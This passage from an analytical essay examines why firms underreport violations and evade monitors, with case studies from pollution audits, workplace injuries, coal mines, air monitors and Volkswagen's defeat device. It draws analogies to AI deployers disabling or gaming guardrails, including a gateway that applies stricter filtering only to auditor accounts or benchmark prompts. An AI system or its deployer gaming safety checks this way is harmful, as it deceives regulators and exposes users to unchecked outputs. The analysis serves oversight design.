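Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested these predictions in a computer laboratory. Subjects chose how much to earn from production, knowing that higher earnings brought a higher risk of an accident, and faced a possible audit and fine. In some versions, they could report an accident for a lower fine, and in some of those they had to pay to learn whether one had happened. Many subjects reported when the lower fine made it worthwhile. The experimenters could get a significant number of reports without reducing care when this information was free, but more reporting came with less care when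 subjects had to pay for it, as the theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence that people follow the incentives when they can see them. However, the subjects knew their exact chance of an audit and had no customers or colleagues to worry about.

### Reasons not to know

Self-auditing can also make a firm easier to catch, because it leaves records. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) built their model in *Environmental Self-Auditing* around this problem. They describe how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about. Because Coors did report, the case doesn't show that firms always follow the inequality, but it gave other firms a reason not to examine their own breweries.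 Industry was asking for stronger legal protection at the time, which is a reason to discount somewhat its accounts of how much it feared self-audits.

Suppose the fine for a violation is $2 million, and a deployer's search leaves a report in its files that raises the chance of detection from 4 to 12 per cent. Once the report exists, the expected fine for staying silent is $240,000, so the deployer would report itself and pay any fine up to that amount. But if the fine for self-reporting is $200,000, a deployer that anticipates this will prefer not to search, because its expected fine for a violation without a search is only $80,000.

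Running a safety check at all can raise the same difficulty. A guardrail in detect mode produces a dated list of harmful answers that reached customers, which a court might later demand, whereas a deployer without the guardrail has no such list. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without affecting the chance of punishment, from policing measures, such as monitoring and investigation, which raise that chance. The paper is about employees' misconduct, but the distinction also applies to guardrails. A filter that blocks bad answers is mainly preventive, while its log is a policing measure. A deployer that fears fines and lawsuits may therefore want the filter without the log, but an outsider needs the log to tell whether the filter ran.

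*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that companies have a perverse incentive to stay ignorant of the harms their algorithms cause, because they can be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew about. They can also be liable for dangers they should have foreseen, so ignorance is only a partial defence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that firms with cyber insurance sometimes bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and expects firms to do the same with AI. It proposes an incident database that would accept voluntary, anonymised reports. Firms would then risk almost nothing by reporting a failure, but the regulator could not use the report to act against them.

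Another remedy, proposed by Pfaff and Sanchirico, is to impose higher fines on firms that did not investigate. If the deployer in the example faced a fine of $3 million instead of $2 million for a violation it had never looked for, it would look for violations as long as the fine for a self-reported one was no more than $60,000, three times the earlier limit. But the regulator has to know whether the firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging this from how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and whether the firm corrected it.

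Courts might also ask why a firm didn't know. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes separating wilful blindness, in which a company deliberately avoids a procedure that would reveal the truth, from recklessness and negligence. Under this scheme, a manager who refuses to open a coverage report for fear of its contents is wilfully blind. A company that knowingly deploys a high-stakes system without validating it is reckless, and one that merely fails to build a way to find its errors is negligent. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on the firm's motives, which it can leave unrecorded along with its findings.

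Colorado's new AI law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, so deployers have little reason to look for violations early. A deployer whose filter has been switched off can wait for the attorney general's letter, switch the filter back on in minutes, and still avoid a penalty. The expected fine for not looking for such lapses is therefore close to zero.

### Honesty without inspectors

A bank whose chatbot leaks account numbers may lose customers as well as face fines, which gives it a reason to run safety checks even if no one inspects it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms that use AI bear some of the costs of unsafe models. The developer invests in safety because it can then charge those firms more, and competition among the firms generally raises that investment. This result is theoretical, and it concerns how much companies spend on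 safety, not whether they report their failures.

Reputation is a weaker motive for confessing, because a confession also damages it. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million in business if a newspaper revealed that its filter had been off, but only $1 million if the bank announced this itself. With a $2 million fine and a 4 per cent chance of discovery, silence costs $480,000 on average, so the bank would stay silent even if the regulator offered full immunity. At 10 per cent, silence costs $1.2 million, and the bank would confess if the fine for self-reporting were no more than $200,000. Reputation therefore also needs outside detection to motivate a confession. At any level of detection, it encourages the bank to turn the filter back on and tell nobody, which protects future customers but leaves outsiders unaware of the failure.

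Liability to victims works in much the same way if victims can trace the harm. A customer who loses money because an agent paid the wrong account will probably find out, but an applicant who gets bad advice from an unchecked chatbot may never connect the harm to the advice. Very large penalties can also backfire. Hamdani and Klement, legal scholars writing after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring for misconduct inside it. Arlen and Kraakman propose setting penalties high and reducing them for firms that monitor, investigate and report. These firms would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of $50,000 and a 5 per cent chance of detection, they would pay $1 million.

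Whistleblowers raise r directly. If ten employees know that a filter is off, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling a regulator or a journalist, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent, more than twice the inspector's 4 per cent in the example. But nobody can report a check that has been timing out unnoticed for months, and a firm that avoids looking for failures also limits the number of potential witnesses.

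Professional norms are harder to express as an inequality. Some engineers will report a lapse because they think it is right, even if it harms their employer. Such norms may help explain why OpenAI and Google published unflattering findings about their own models, though neither company faced much punishment for doing so.

Other features of real enforcement make honesty less likely than the example suggests. Heyes notes that statutes often cap fines and that a firm can't pay more than it owns, which limits how far high fines can replace inspections. If the deployer is a subsidiary with $500,000 in assets, it can pay only $500,000 of a $2 million fine. The expected fine at 4 per cent detection is then $20,000, so even full immunity won't persuade the subsidiary to spend $30,000 looking for failures. Heyes cites evidence that large US corporations have placed environmentally risky work in subsidiaries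 with few assets to limit their liability.

Firms can also spend money to lower r. In Heyes's own model, they invest in being hard to inspect, for instance by setting up clean but redundant areas of a plant for inspectors to sample. More frequent inspections can make matters worse by encouraging this spending, while more thorough inspections discourage it. A deployer could do something similar very cheaply by keeping a demonstration copy of its chatbot with every filter on.

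### Required reports

The firm in these examples reports its failures voluntarily. Stafford calls this self-policing and distinguishes it from self-reporting in a narrower sense, in which a firm must give the authorities information about its conduct whether or not it has broken a rule. (Kaplow and Shavell use "self-reporting" for both.) The US Clean Water Act, for example, requires firms to measure and report their discharges even when these are within the limits. Mandatory reporting is common in pollution control. Heyes cites a finding that US state agencies required it, on average, of 28 per cent of air pollution sources and 84 per cent of water pollution sources. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) presents an early model of a firm that may break both the pollution limit and the duty to report.

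For a deployer, self-policing would mean voluntarily telling a regulator, for example, that its output filter had been off for six weeks. Mandatory self-reporting would mean filing a coverage figure every month, good or bad. The monthly duty makes it harder for the deployer to stay ignorant of its coverage, because the regulator can notice a missing report without an inspection. But the deployer can still report "100 per cent" without measuring it, or after finding that the true figure was 69 per cent.

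Whether lying pays also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a false report adds $3 million to the $2 million fine, for a total of $5 million. If the chance of detection is 4 per cent, a deployer that knows its true figure expects a lie to cost $200,000, and it will tell the truth if the penalty for the admitted lapse is no higher than that. At 0.5 per cent, the limit falls to $25,000. But lying requires someone to enter a number they know is wrong, and some employees who would leave a log unopened will probably refuse.

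## How much do firms underreport when they inspect themselves?

The cleanest measurement comes from Norway, where the environmental regulator randomly assigned firms either to inspect themselves or to be visited by inspectors. Telle (2012) reports in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* that inspectors found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while only 30 per cent of the self-audits revealed one.

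Regulators usually send inspectors to firms they already suspect, so comparing inspectors' findings with firms' own reports would partly measure how well the inspectors choose their targets. Because the choice in Norway was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of violations, so the difference comes from whether inspectors or the firms themselves did the checking.

### The Norwegian experiment

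The firms imported electronics, toys, construction products and other manufactured goods from Asia, and the regulator wanted to know whether the goods contained hazardous substances. Customs records listed about 2,000 such importers. Before 2007 the regulator checked them only after a tip. It began a regular programme that year, with enough staff to visit about 50 firms annually. It grouped the importers by type, size and potential harm, put each group in random order, and worked down the lists.

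Both kinds of audit used the same form, which was about eight pages long and covered the firm's knowledge of the rules, the substances in its products and its handling of hazardous waste. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the form and mailed it in. In an on-site audit, an official filled it in at the firm. Someone at the regulator's office then read each form and decided whether it showed a violation. The results cover 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits.

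The gap of 24 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, it probably lies between 14 and 34 points, and it grows slightly, to 28, when Telle adjusts for the year and the type of firm. Self-audits revealed 44 per cent fewer violators than visits did. (Telle writes "80 percent fewer", but visits revealed 80 per cent more violators than self-audits did.) Inspectors presumably miss some violations too, in which case the self-audits missed more than these figures show.

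A regulator can still learn something from a clean self-audit, meaning one that reveals no violation. Suppose an inspector would have found a violation at every firm whose own form revealed one. Then of 100 firms that audit themselves, 54 have a violation, but only 30 reveal it. Of the 70 clean forms, 24, or 34 per cent, are wrong. A regulator holding a clean form can therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the firm is in violation from 54 per cent to 34 per cent. That is useful given how little a mailed form costs, but nobody would want to rely on it where a violation could hurt someone.

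Telle describes the gap as evasion, which may be too strong. An importer may not know what is in a toy it bought from a supplier, and an inspector who asks to see the paperwork might find out on the spot. Telle concedes that ignorance, some of it self-imposed, could explain part of the gap, and that visits and self-audits may detect different kinds of violations. The regulator recorded only whether a firm had a violation, not how serious it was, so the missing violations could be mostly minor or mostly serious. The experiment was also small and covered only one area of Norwegian regulation, and nobody knows whether a bank reporting on its chatbot would underreport more or less than a toy importer.

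The firms had some reason to avoid outright lies. The Norwegian regulator seldom refers cases for prosecution, but falsified records are among the few things it does refer. A firm that wanted to hide a violation was therefore safer giving a vague answer than a false one.

Audits also seem to have changed what firms did afterwards. The following year, the regulator randomly selected many of the same firms again. Of those audited the year before, 26 per cent had a violation, against 41 per cent of those not audited. The reduction was 28 percentage points after an on-site audit and 12 after a self-audit, which suggests that even filling in a form improves compliance somewhat. However, most of the follow-up audits were also self-audits, so some of the improvement could come from firms having learned which answers cause trouble. Telle's adjustments do not fully remove this problem.

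The regulator also tried a cheaper approach, writing to randomly chosen importers to remind them of the rules, tell them that it would audit more firms, and warn that it might report serious violations to the police. The letter apparently had no effect. The regulator found violations at 41 per cent of the audited firms that had received it and 33 per cent of those that had not. The higher rate among recipients could be due to chance, and the difference nearly disappears after adjustment.

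Firms may have thrown the letter away or not believed it. Telle thinks the more likely reason is that the regulator normally responds to a first violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to fix the problem. A firm that expects a warning first loses little by waiting for an inspector to find the violation. In the earlier inequality, raising the chance of detection, r, has little effect if the fine, f, is close to zero. Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations would put AI deployers in much the same position.

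### Injuries that never reach the log

Workplace injuries allow a different test, because hospitals or insurers often have records of them that the employer does not control. In the United States, most employers with more than ten workers in the riskier industries must keep a log of every work injury that needs more than first aid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, uses the totals to choose which workplaces to inspect, so an employer that records fewer injuries is less likely to be inspected.

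OSHA audits the logs at about 250 of the 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year. A consultancy that analysed the audits of records from 2003 to 2005 found the records more than 90 per cent accurate. But in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned how reliable the audits were. It reported that inspectors compared each log with medical, compensation, accident and absence records, all of which came from the employer. If an employer kept an injury out of all its files, only interviews with workers could reveal it. Inspectors interviewed workers in about half of the audits, and usually fewer than the procedure recommended. They also arrived about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left.

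Researchers get very different results when they start from records that the employer did not write. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state within 24 hours when a worker is hospitalized overnight for an acute work injury. The state's 134 hospitals separately report the patients they admit with work-related injuries. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the two sets of reports for 2016 to 2018 by worker's name, company, date and injury.

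| | Hospital reported the worker | Hospital did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer reported the worker** | 611 | 649 |
| **Employer did not** | 1,627 | Unknown |

The two sources together identified 2,887 injured workers, and employers had reported 1,260 of them (43.6 per cent). The injuries were serious, with fractures the most common. Employers reported only 36 per cent of the head injuries, and large companies complied more often than small ones.

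Employers probably reported less than 43.6 per cent of injured workers, because the total behind that figure leaves out workers whom neither source reported. Employers had reported 611 of the 2,238 workers known from hospitals, or 27 per cent. If they reported the same share of the workers the hospitals missed, their 1,260 reports are 27 per cent of the true total, which is then about 4,600. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that a case missing from one source is no more likely to be missing from the other, which is doubtful here. The hospitals mostly identified work injuries by looking for patients whose bills they expected workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, to pay. If an employer persuaded a worker to use private health insurance instead, the case could be missing from both sources, and the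 true total would be higher than 4,600.

Boden and Ozonoff, in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method on a larger scale. They took the cases that employers had reported from their logs to the government's annual injury survey in six states between 1998 and 2002, and linked them one by one to compensation claims. According to *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made*, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept workers off work, and the compensation systems missed over 180,000. About 69,000 appeared in neither. Claims were the more complete record, as one would expect, because workers have to make a claim to be paid.

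*Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites other studies in which the survey undercounted cases by 20 to 70 per cent relative to compensation claims. Not all of this gap is misreporting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* notes that each state has its own definition of a compensable injury, while the logs follow a national one. Some claims also enter the compensation system after the survey year has closed. The Michigan study avoids most of this problem because both sets of reports used the same definition of an acute work injury, and it still found that employers had left out more than half of the cases.

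The missing reports mattered in Michigan. Inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces where someone had been hurt, typically within one to five months, and at 246 of them the employer had still not fixed the hazard.

### Paying for a low count

Some injuries are missing from employers' logs because workers never report them. Many companies reward workers when their site records few injuries. Suppose each of 50 workers will get $200 if the site goes three months without a recordable injury, and in the eleventh week one of them sprains a wrist. Reporting the injury would cost that worker $200 and the other 49 a total of $9,800, and they would all know who was injured. The bonus is meant to encourage safe work, but workers can also earn it by not reporting injuries.

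GAO surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. About half knew of such bonus schemes at workplaces they dealt with. Of these clinicians, 72 per cent thought the schemes encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters thought workers sometimes avoided reporting injuries because of them. If the schemes do both, a company can't tell from a falling injury count whether fewer workers are getting hurt or fewer are reporting it. Among clinicians who had felt pressure from workers to play down an injury, 61 per cent knew of bonus schemes, compared with 41 per cent of those who had felt none. This correlation is what one would expect if the bonuses discourage reporting, though dangerous workplaces may also be more likely to have both bonus schemes and workers who play down injuries.

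Workers fear punishment as well as the loss of a prize. Two-thirds of the clinicians had seen workers afraid of disciplinary action for reporting an injury. Some employers require a drug test after any reported injury, even without signs of drug use, and union representatives told GAO that this discourages workers from reporting injuries.

Employers have their own reasons to keep injuries off the log. Their insurance premiums rise with their injury rate, and in construction a high rate can lose them contracts. An injury that needs only first aid does not count, so the easiest way to keep one off the log is to influence how the clinic treats it. More than a third of the clinicians said company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury off the log but was inadequate. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until somebody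 certified that first aid was enough.

An AI deployer could create the same incentive without noticing. If a company pays its chatbot team a bonus for logging few harmful answers, the team can earn it by making the chatbot safer, by narrowing the definition of harm, or by letting the check time out more often.

### Reports that nobody files

Since 2017, OSHA has required many employers to send in a yearly summary of their injuries, even if they had none. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that employers filed summaries for 35 per cent of the workplaces that met the reporting criteria for 2016, 42 per cent for 2017 and 46 per cent for 2018. GAO derived the number of workplaces from census data that do not quite match those criteria, so it warned that these figures alone cannot establish who broke the law. OSHA officials accepted that compliance was low.

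They suggested that employers might not know of the rule, think it did not apply to them, have had trouble with the website, or not want to file. There is good evidence of confusion, because about a quarter of the summaries OSHA received came from workplaces that did not have to send one and so were unlikely to be hiding anything.

But an employer that wanted to hide ran almost no risk. In the first year it checked, OSHA identified nearly 239,000 employers as possible non-filers and put 750 of them on its list for special inspections. It then inspected about a quarter of the workplaces on that list. If it had inspected the non-filers at the same rate as the rest of the list, each possible non-filer would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of a visit, and officials said that most visits went instead to workplaces that had reported high injury rates. A dangerous workplace could therefore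 lower its chance of inspection by not filing. Between December 2017 and September 2019, OSHA cited 255 employers for failing to file.

Official counts of violations are a poor guide to how much employers leave out, because the counts depend heavily on enforcement. Until April 2012, OSHA had about five and a half years to cite an employer for leaving an injury out of its log. A federal court then cut this to six months. The number of inspections that found at least one record-keeping violation fell by nearly 37 per cent between the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years and kept falling until 2014. It fell because OSHA had less time to catch violations, rather than because employers kept better records.

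### Dust samples from coal mines

For decades, US coal mine operators collected the dust samples that the regulator measured. In the early 1990s, US law limited the fine dust in a mine's air, generally to 2 milligrams per cubic metre, because such dust scars miners' lungs. A pump drew air through a hose into a sealed plastic cassette, where the dust collected on a filter, and the operator posted the cassette to a government laboratory to be weighed. A lighter filter could mean that the air was cleaner or that someone had removed dust from the filter.

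An easy way to do that is to blow into the cassette from the wrong end. Robert Thaxton, a government industrial hygienist, tried it on a few dozen cassettes in 1983 and found that it left a white circle in the middle of the filter. In 1989 a laboratory technician noticed one on a filter from the Peabody Coal Company. The government began examining filters from mines nationwide, and in April and June 1991 it issued about 4,700 citations to some 847 mines, with proposed penalties of about $6.5 million. These figures come from the 1995 ruling of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, reproduced in Ezel's *Keystone Coal Mining Corporation (FMSHRC Master Docket 91-1)*.

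The government lost the case. Its experts testified that deliberate blowing was the most probable cause of the white centres. The operators' experts said accidents could also cause them, and one twice dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a sampling hose in the courtroom, producing a white centre each time. The judge found that many filters from the accident tests looked just like the cited ones. He also found that the gap between filter and foil varied between cassettes, and that a narrow gap made white centres more likely.

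The two sides' statisticians also disagreed about when white centres began to decline. The laboratory had started rejecting filters with white centres in March 1990. The government's statistician saw a marked drop from then on, as if the operators had realised that tampering no longer worked, but the operators' statistician saw a steady decline that had begun in September 1989. The judge was not persuaded that the drop showed misconduct. The Commission upheld his decision, holding that a white centre did not by itself prove tampering, and threw out all 75 citations against the one mine that had gone to a full trial.

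Marks (1995), one of the three commissioners, dissented strongly in an opinion published as *In re*. He wrote that 847 operators, about a third of the industry, had been cited. He objected that the judge had made the government rule out every innocent cause, which is more than prosecutors have to do even in a criminal trial. He also thought the rule banned any change to a filter's weight while the operator had it, deliberate or not. He noted that Peabody had pleaded guilty to altering samples, in part by forcing air into the cassettes, and had paid a $500,000 fine.

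Marks has a point about the burden of proof, but we still can't calculate a rate of cheating from this case. At least one large company tampered with its samples. Cheating could account for anywhere from very few to nearly all of the other white centres, because an accident could leave the same mark as a deliberate puff of air. The filters also wouldn't reveal every kind of cheating. If an operator hung the pump in clean air, the filter would be light and look normal.

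An AI deployer's log can be similarly ambiguous. If a run of requests has no output check, the guardrail may have timed out or somebody may have turned it off during a busy week. A regulator with only the log may be unable to prove which.

The scandal led to better equipment. GAO's *Mine Safety and Health* (1993) reviewed the tamper-resistant cassettes and pumps that the mine safety agency had developed. A cassette that resists blowing deals with the argument over white centres, because the regulator no longer has to guess what happened to the filter, but it doesn't control where the operator puts the pump.

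*Focusing on Coal Workers' Lung Diseases*, a comparison of China, Australia and the United States, reports that an outside body generally takes the personal dust samples in New South Wales coal mines, while Chinese mines do their own sampling and report the results to local officials. Self-sampling in China led to several false reports and cases of concealment. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two places differ in much besides who takes the samples.

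### Lying, not looking and not knowing

A firm's report can understate its violations because somebody lied, nobody looked, or the people responsible did not know what they had to report. Each cause can produce the same amount of underreporting, but a regulator would have to respond to each differently.

Lying is the hardest to count because proving it usually takes a confession or a witness, so the known cases are bound to be a small, unrepresentative sample. Peabody's guilty plea is solid evidence of lying, and the clinician's story of the manager who shopped around for a diagnosis is weaker evidence.

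When a firm avoids looking for problems, the person who signs its report can leave them out without lying. A safety manager can truthfully record every injury that workers mention, even if bonuses for low injury counts discourage them from mentioning some. A Norwegian importer that expects only a warning for a first violation has no reason to ask its suppliers about possible violations, and can then fill in the form without knowingly stating anything false. A firm can also avoid recording bad results by skipping measurements on the days when it expects them.

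Employers often don't know what they have to report. Some sent OSHA summaries they weren't required to send, and Michigan employers reported 257 cases that fell outside the rule, including heart attacks, car crashes and emergency department visits without an overnight stay. But the Michigan employers also missed at least 1,627 cases, more than six times as many as they wrongly included. Confusion about the rule's details can't explain that imbalance, because it should lead to mistakes in both directions. An employer that had never heard of the rule would err only by leaving cases out, but so would one that was hiding them, and these numbers don't distinguish between the two.

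The Norwegian letter explained the most relevant rules to importers, but those who received it had no fewer violations than importers who did not. If they read it, ignorance of the law was probably not their main problem. They may still not have known what was in their products, and finding out takes more effort than reading a letter.

Suppose a deployer reports 100 per cent coverage for its output check when the true figure is 69.3 per cent. Someone may have changed the number, the company may never have compared its gateway's log with its traffic, or its engineers may have assumed that streamed answers did not count. A heavy fine for false statements would deter people from changing the number, but it might also encourage companies not to measure coverage, since a company that never measures it can't knowingly misstate it. Requiring companies to measure coverage and report the raw counts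 would address that problem. The definition of coverage would also need to mention streamed answers so that engineers don't leave them out.

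## Do firms and agencies switch off monitoring when results would be bad?

Some US air-quality agencies appear to have stopped measuring pollution on days when they expected it to be high. Leaving out the worst days understates pollution even if every reading is accurate. An AI deployer's records would likewise understate problems if its output check were switched off during its worst week.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much pollution outdoor air may contain, and states run the monitors that show whether each county is within the limits. If a county exceeds them, the state has to draw up rules for individual plants, and any factory that adds capacity there must install the cleanest technology in use, whatever it costs. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows when high pollution is expected.

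Agencies that monitor air quality also have room to skip polluted days. According to *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), a monitor can typically miss up to 25 per cent of its required readings each quarter. The EPA leaves the missing days out of its averages, which amounts to assuming that they were average days. Suppose a county has 70 days in a quarter with 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, and 20 days with 30. Its true average is 16, above the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. If the monitor misses 15 of the 20 dirtier days, it still has 83 per cent of its readings, and the measured average falls to 13.2.

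### Gaps on alert days

Starting on 9 September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days as political retaliation, causing huge traffic jams. An air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap since the state installed it a decade earlier. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, which fits a malfunction at least as well as a deliberate shutdown. Zou told Resources Radio, a podcast from the research institute Resources for the Future, that we will probably never know what happened.

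The economists could still test whether the monitor's gaps over several years fell on days when the authorities expected bad air. They identified those days from public alerts, which local agencies often issue a day ahead when they forecast unhealthy air. Jersey City had 21 separate alerts between 2007 and 2014. For each one, the economists compared how often the monitor recorded data in the week around the alert with how often it did so 11 to 30 days before or after.

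The monitor normally recorded data on 88 per cent of days. The figure was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert, and 28.6 points lower on the alert day and the day before. The monitor recorded data on about 25 of those 42 days, compared with 37 at the normal rate. To test whether chance could explain the gaps, the economists moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculated the difference for the week around each. Only 1.4 per cent of the random sets gave a difference as large as the real one.

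Mu and colleagues then ran the test on 1,359 monitors, including the one in Jersey City, that had to record pollution every day. It flagged 11.7 per cent of them, or about 159. At the threshold they used, the test would flag 5 per cent, or 68, by chance, so a flag does not prove that a particular agency did anything unusual. But chance would have produced as many monitors that recorded more around alerts as recorded less, and most of the excess came from monitors that recorded less. Sixty per cent of the flagged monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, when chance would flag about four. The Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia areas had many monitors and very few flags. The monitors that were not flagged showed no drop in recording around alerts on average, so the practice seems to be limited to a minority.

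The penalties seem to matter. A monitor in a county that had exceeded the federal limits was 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, and the pattern held when comparing counties within the same state. Flagged monitors for fine particles also took fewer readings in unusually dirty years, while the others took about the usual number.

When the economists showed their results to EPA staff, the staff suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The economists replied that any such maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks. Maintenance could explain gaps two or three days before an alert, but it doesn't explain well why alert days were among the Jersey City monitor's least reliable, or why counties that faced penalties had a higher rate of flags. Bad weather doesn't seem to be the cause either, since models given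 detailed weather data could not predict when readings would be missing.

These results don't show anyone's motive. A technician might schedule repairs for polluted days because nobody complains about losing that data, or a manager might order a shutdown. Either way, the record has the same gap and the county looks cleaner than it is. The economists also had the impression that federal regulators worry less about gaming by state and local governments than by companies. The findings suggest regulators should worry about both, because an agency that makes no profit from pollution can still want to avoid a penalty.

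An investigator could run a similar test on a guardrail by comparing its coverage around the security team's internal warnings about new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) with its coverage a few weeks earlier or later. A drop would be harder to interpret than one at an air monitor, because a surge of attacks can slow a guardrail until it times out, while pollution in the United States is far below the level that would overwhelm a monitor.

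### One day in six

An agency can also keep its monitor running but arrange for cleaner air on the days it takes readings. The EPA estimated in 1993 that measuring particles every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, while measuring every sixth day cost $21,000. It let many sites measure every sixth day, and at the end of each year it published the next year's dates. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days.

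Almost nothing in ordinary life except the monitoring schedule follows a six-day cycle. Traffic follows a weekly cycle, but monitoring dates that come every six days fall equally often on each day of the week. If the air is consistently different on those dates, the schedule is the likely reason. The satellite took one snapshot each morning and measured particles in the whole column of air, not just at ground level, but these limitations applied equally to all six days.

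Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 of these sites was 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when it was monitored. The gap is small, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it averages in many months when the county was not at risk of exceeding the limits. The gap was more than 7 per cent when fine particles in the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and it disappeared when they had been far below that level.

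The most convincing evidence comes from 490 monitoring sites that closed. The national monitoring calendar continued, so Zou could compare the same cycle of dates before and after each closure. While the sites were open, the air around them was 2.1 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days. After they closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the dates when the monitors would have run. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit.

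It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory gains little from cutting its emissions for a day if its neighbours don't, and it seldom knows how close the county is to the limit. Local governments do know, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to do so on monitored days. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings alone probably don't explain the gap. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Those plants typically run at about 60 per cent of capacity and could move production to another day, but the correlation does not prove that they did.

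The readings in this case were accurate and complete, but they were misleading because everyone knew the measurement dates. A regulator that asked deployers for their guardrail logs from the first Monday of each month could likewise get accurate records of those days but learn little about the rest of the month. Measuring more often may help. At sites that measured one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3 per cent, small enough to be due to chance.

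### Volkswagen's test mode

US regulators test new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using speed patterns that they publish in advance. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised these patterns. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that the cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides during the test but ran with much weaker emission controls on the road, where they sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

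Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor heard about its purpose at a meeting that November, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

The cars really were clean in the laboratory, so better laboratory instruments would not have exposed the software. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, yet both passed the standard laboratory test. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times as much, so road driving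 alone did not explain the other two cars' results.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars and limited their conclusions to the three they tested. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion for customers and for reducing pollution.

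A chatbot deployer could build a test mode quite cheaply by having its gateway apply a stricter guardrail to any request that comes from an auditor's account or matches a question in a public safety benchmark. An outside tester would then need to run something like the road test, sending unpublished questions from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

### The methane monitor at Upper Big Branch

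An electrician at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia bypassed a safety control with some wiring, a simpler method than the special software Volkswagen's engineers wrote to weaken one. Methane can collect near the roof of a mine and explode, so large cutting machines carry a monitor that shuts them down when the gas reaches a dangerous level. On 13 February 2010, the monitor on one machine kept stopping it. NPR's *Massey Mine Workers Disabled Safety Monitor* (2010) reports that, according to three witnesses, a supervisor told the electrician to "bridge" the automatic shutoff, meaning to bypass it so the machine could keep cutting. Miners interviewed for NPR's *Massey Miners* (2010) described disabling monitors as relatively common at the mine.

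The guilty plea of Gary May, superintendent of the Upper Big Branch mine, supports the central claim. May admitted telling miners to rewire a machine's gas detector so that the machine could run illegally, according to *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia. International Coal News links this admission to the events of February 2010. May also admitted ordering the falsification of a safety record and warning miners, often in code, that inspectors were coming. He was sentenced to 21 months in prison.

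On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners. The disabled monitor probably did not cause it. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded that the likely source of ignition was a different machine, a longwall shearer with worn cutting bits and missing water sprays. But MSHA also found that the company had hidden dangers from inspectors in many other ways. Staff on the surface told miners underground when inspectors arrived, and the company changed the ventilation in the areas the inspectors planned to visit. In 2009 the mine had twice as many accidents as the company reported.

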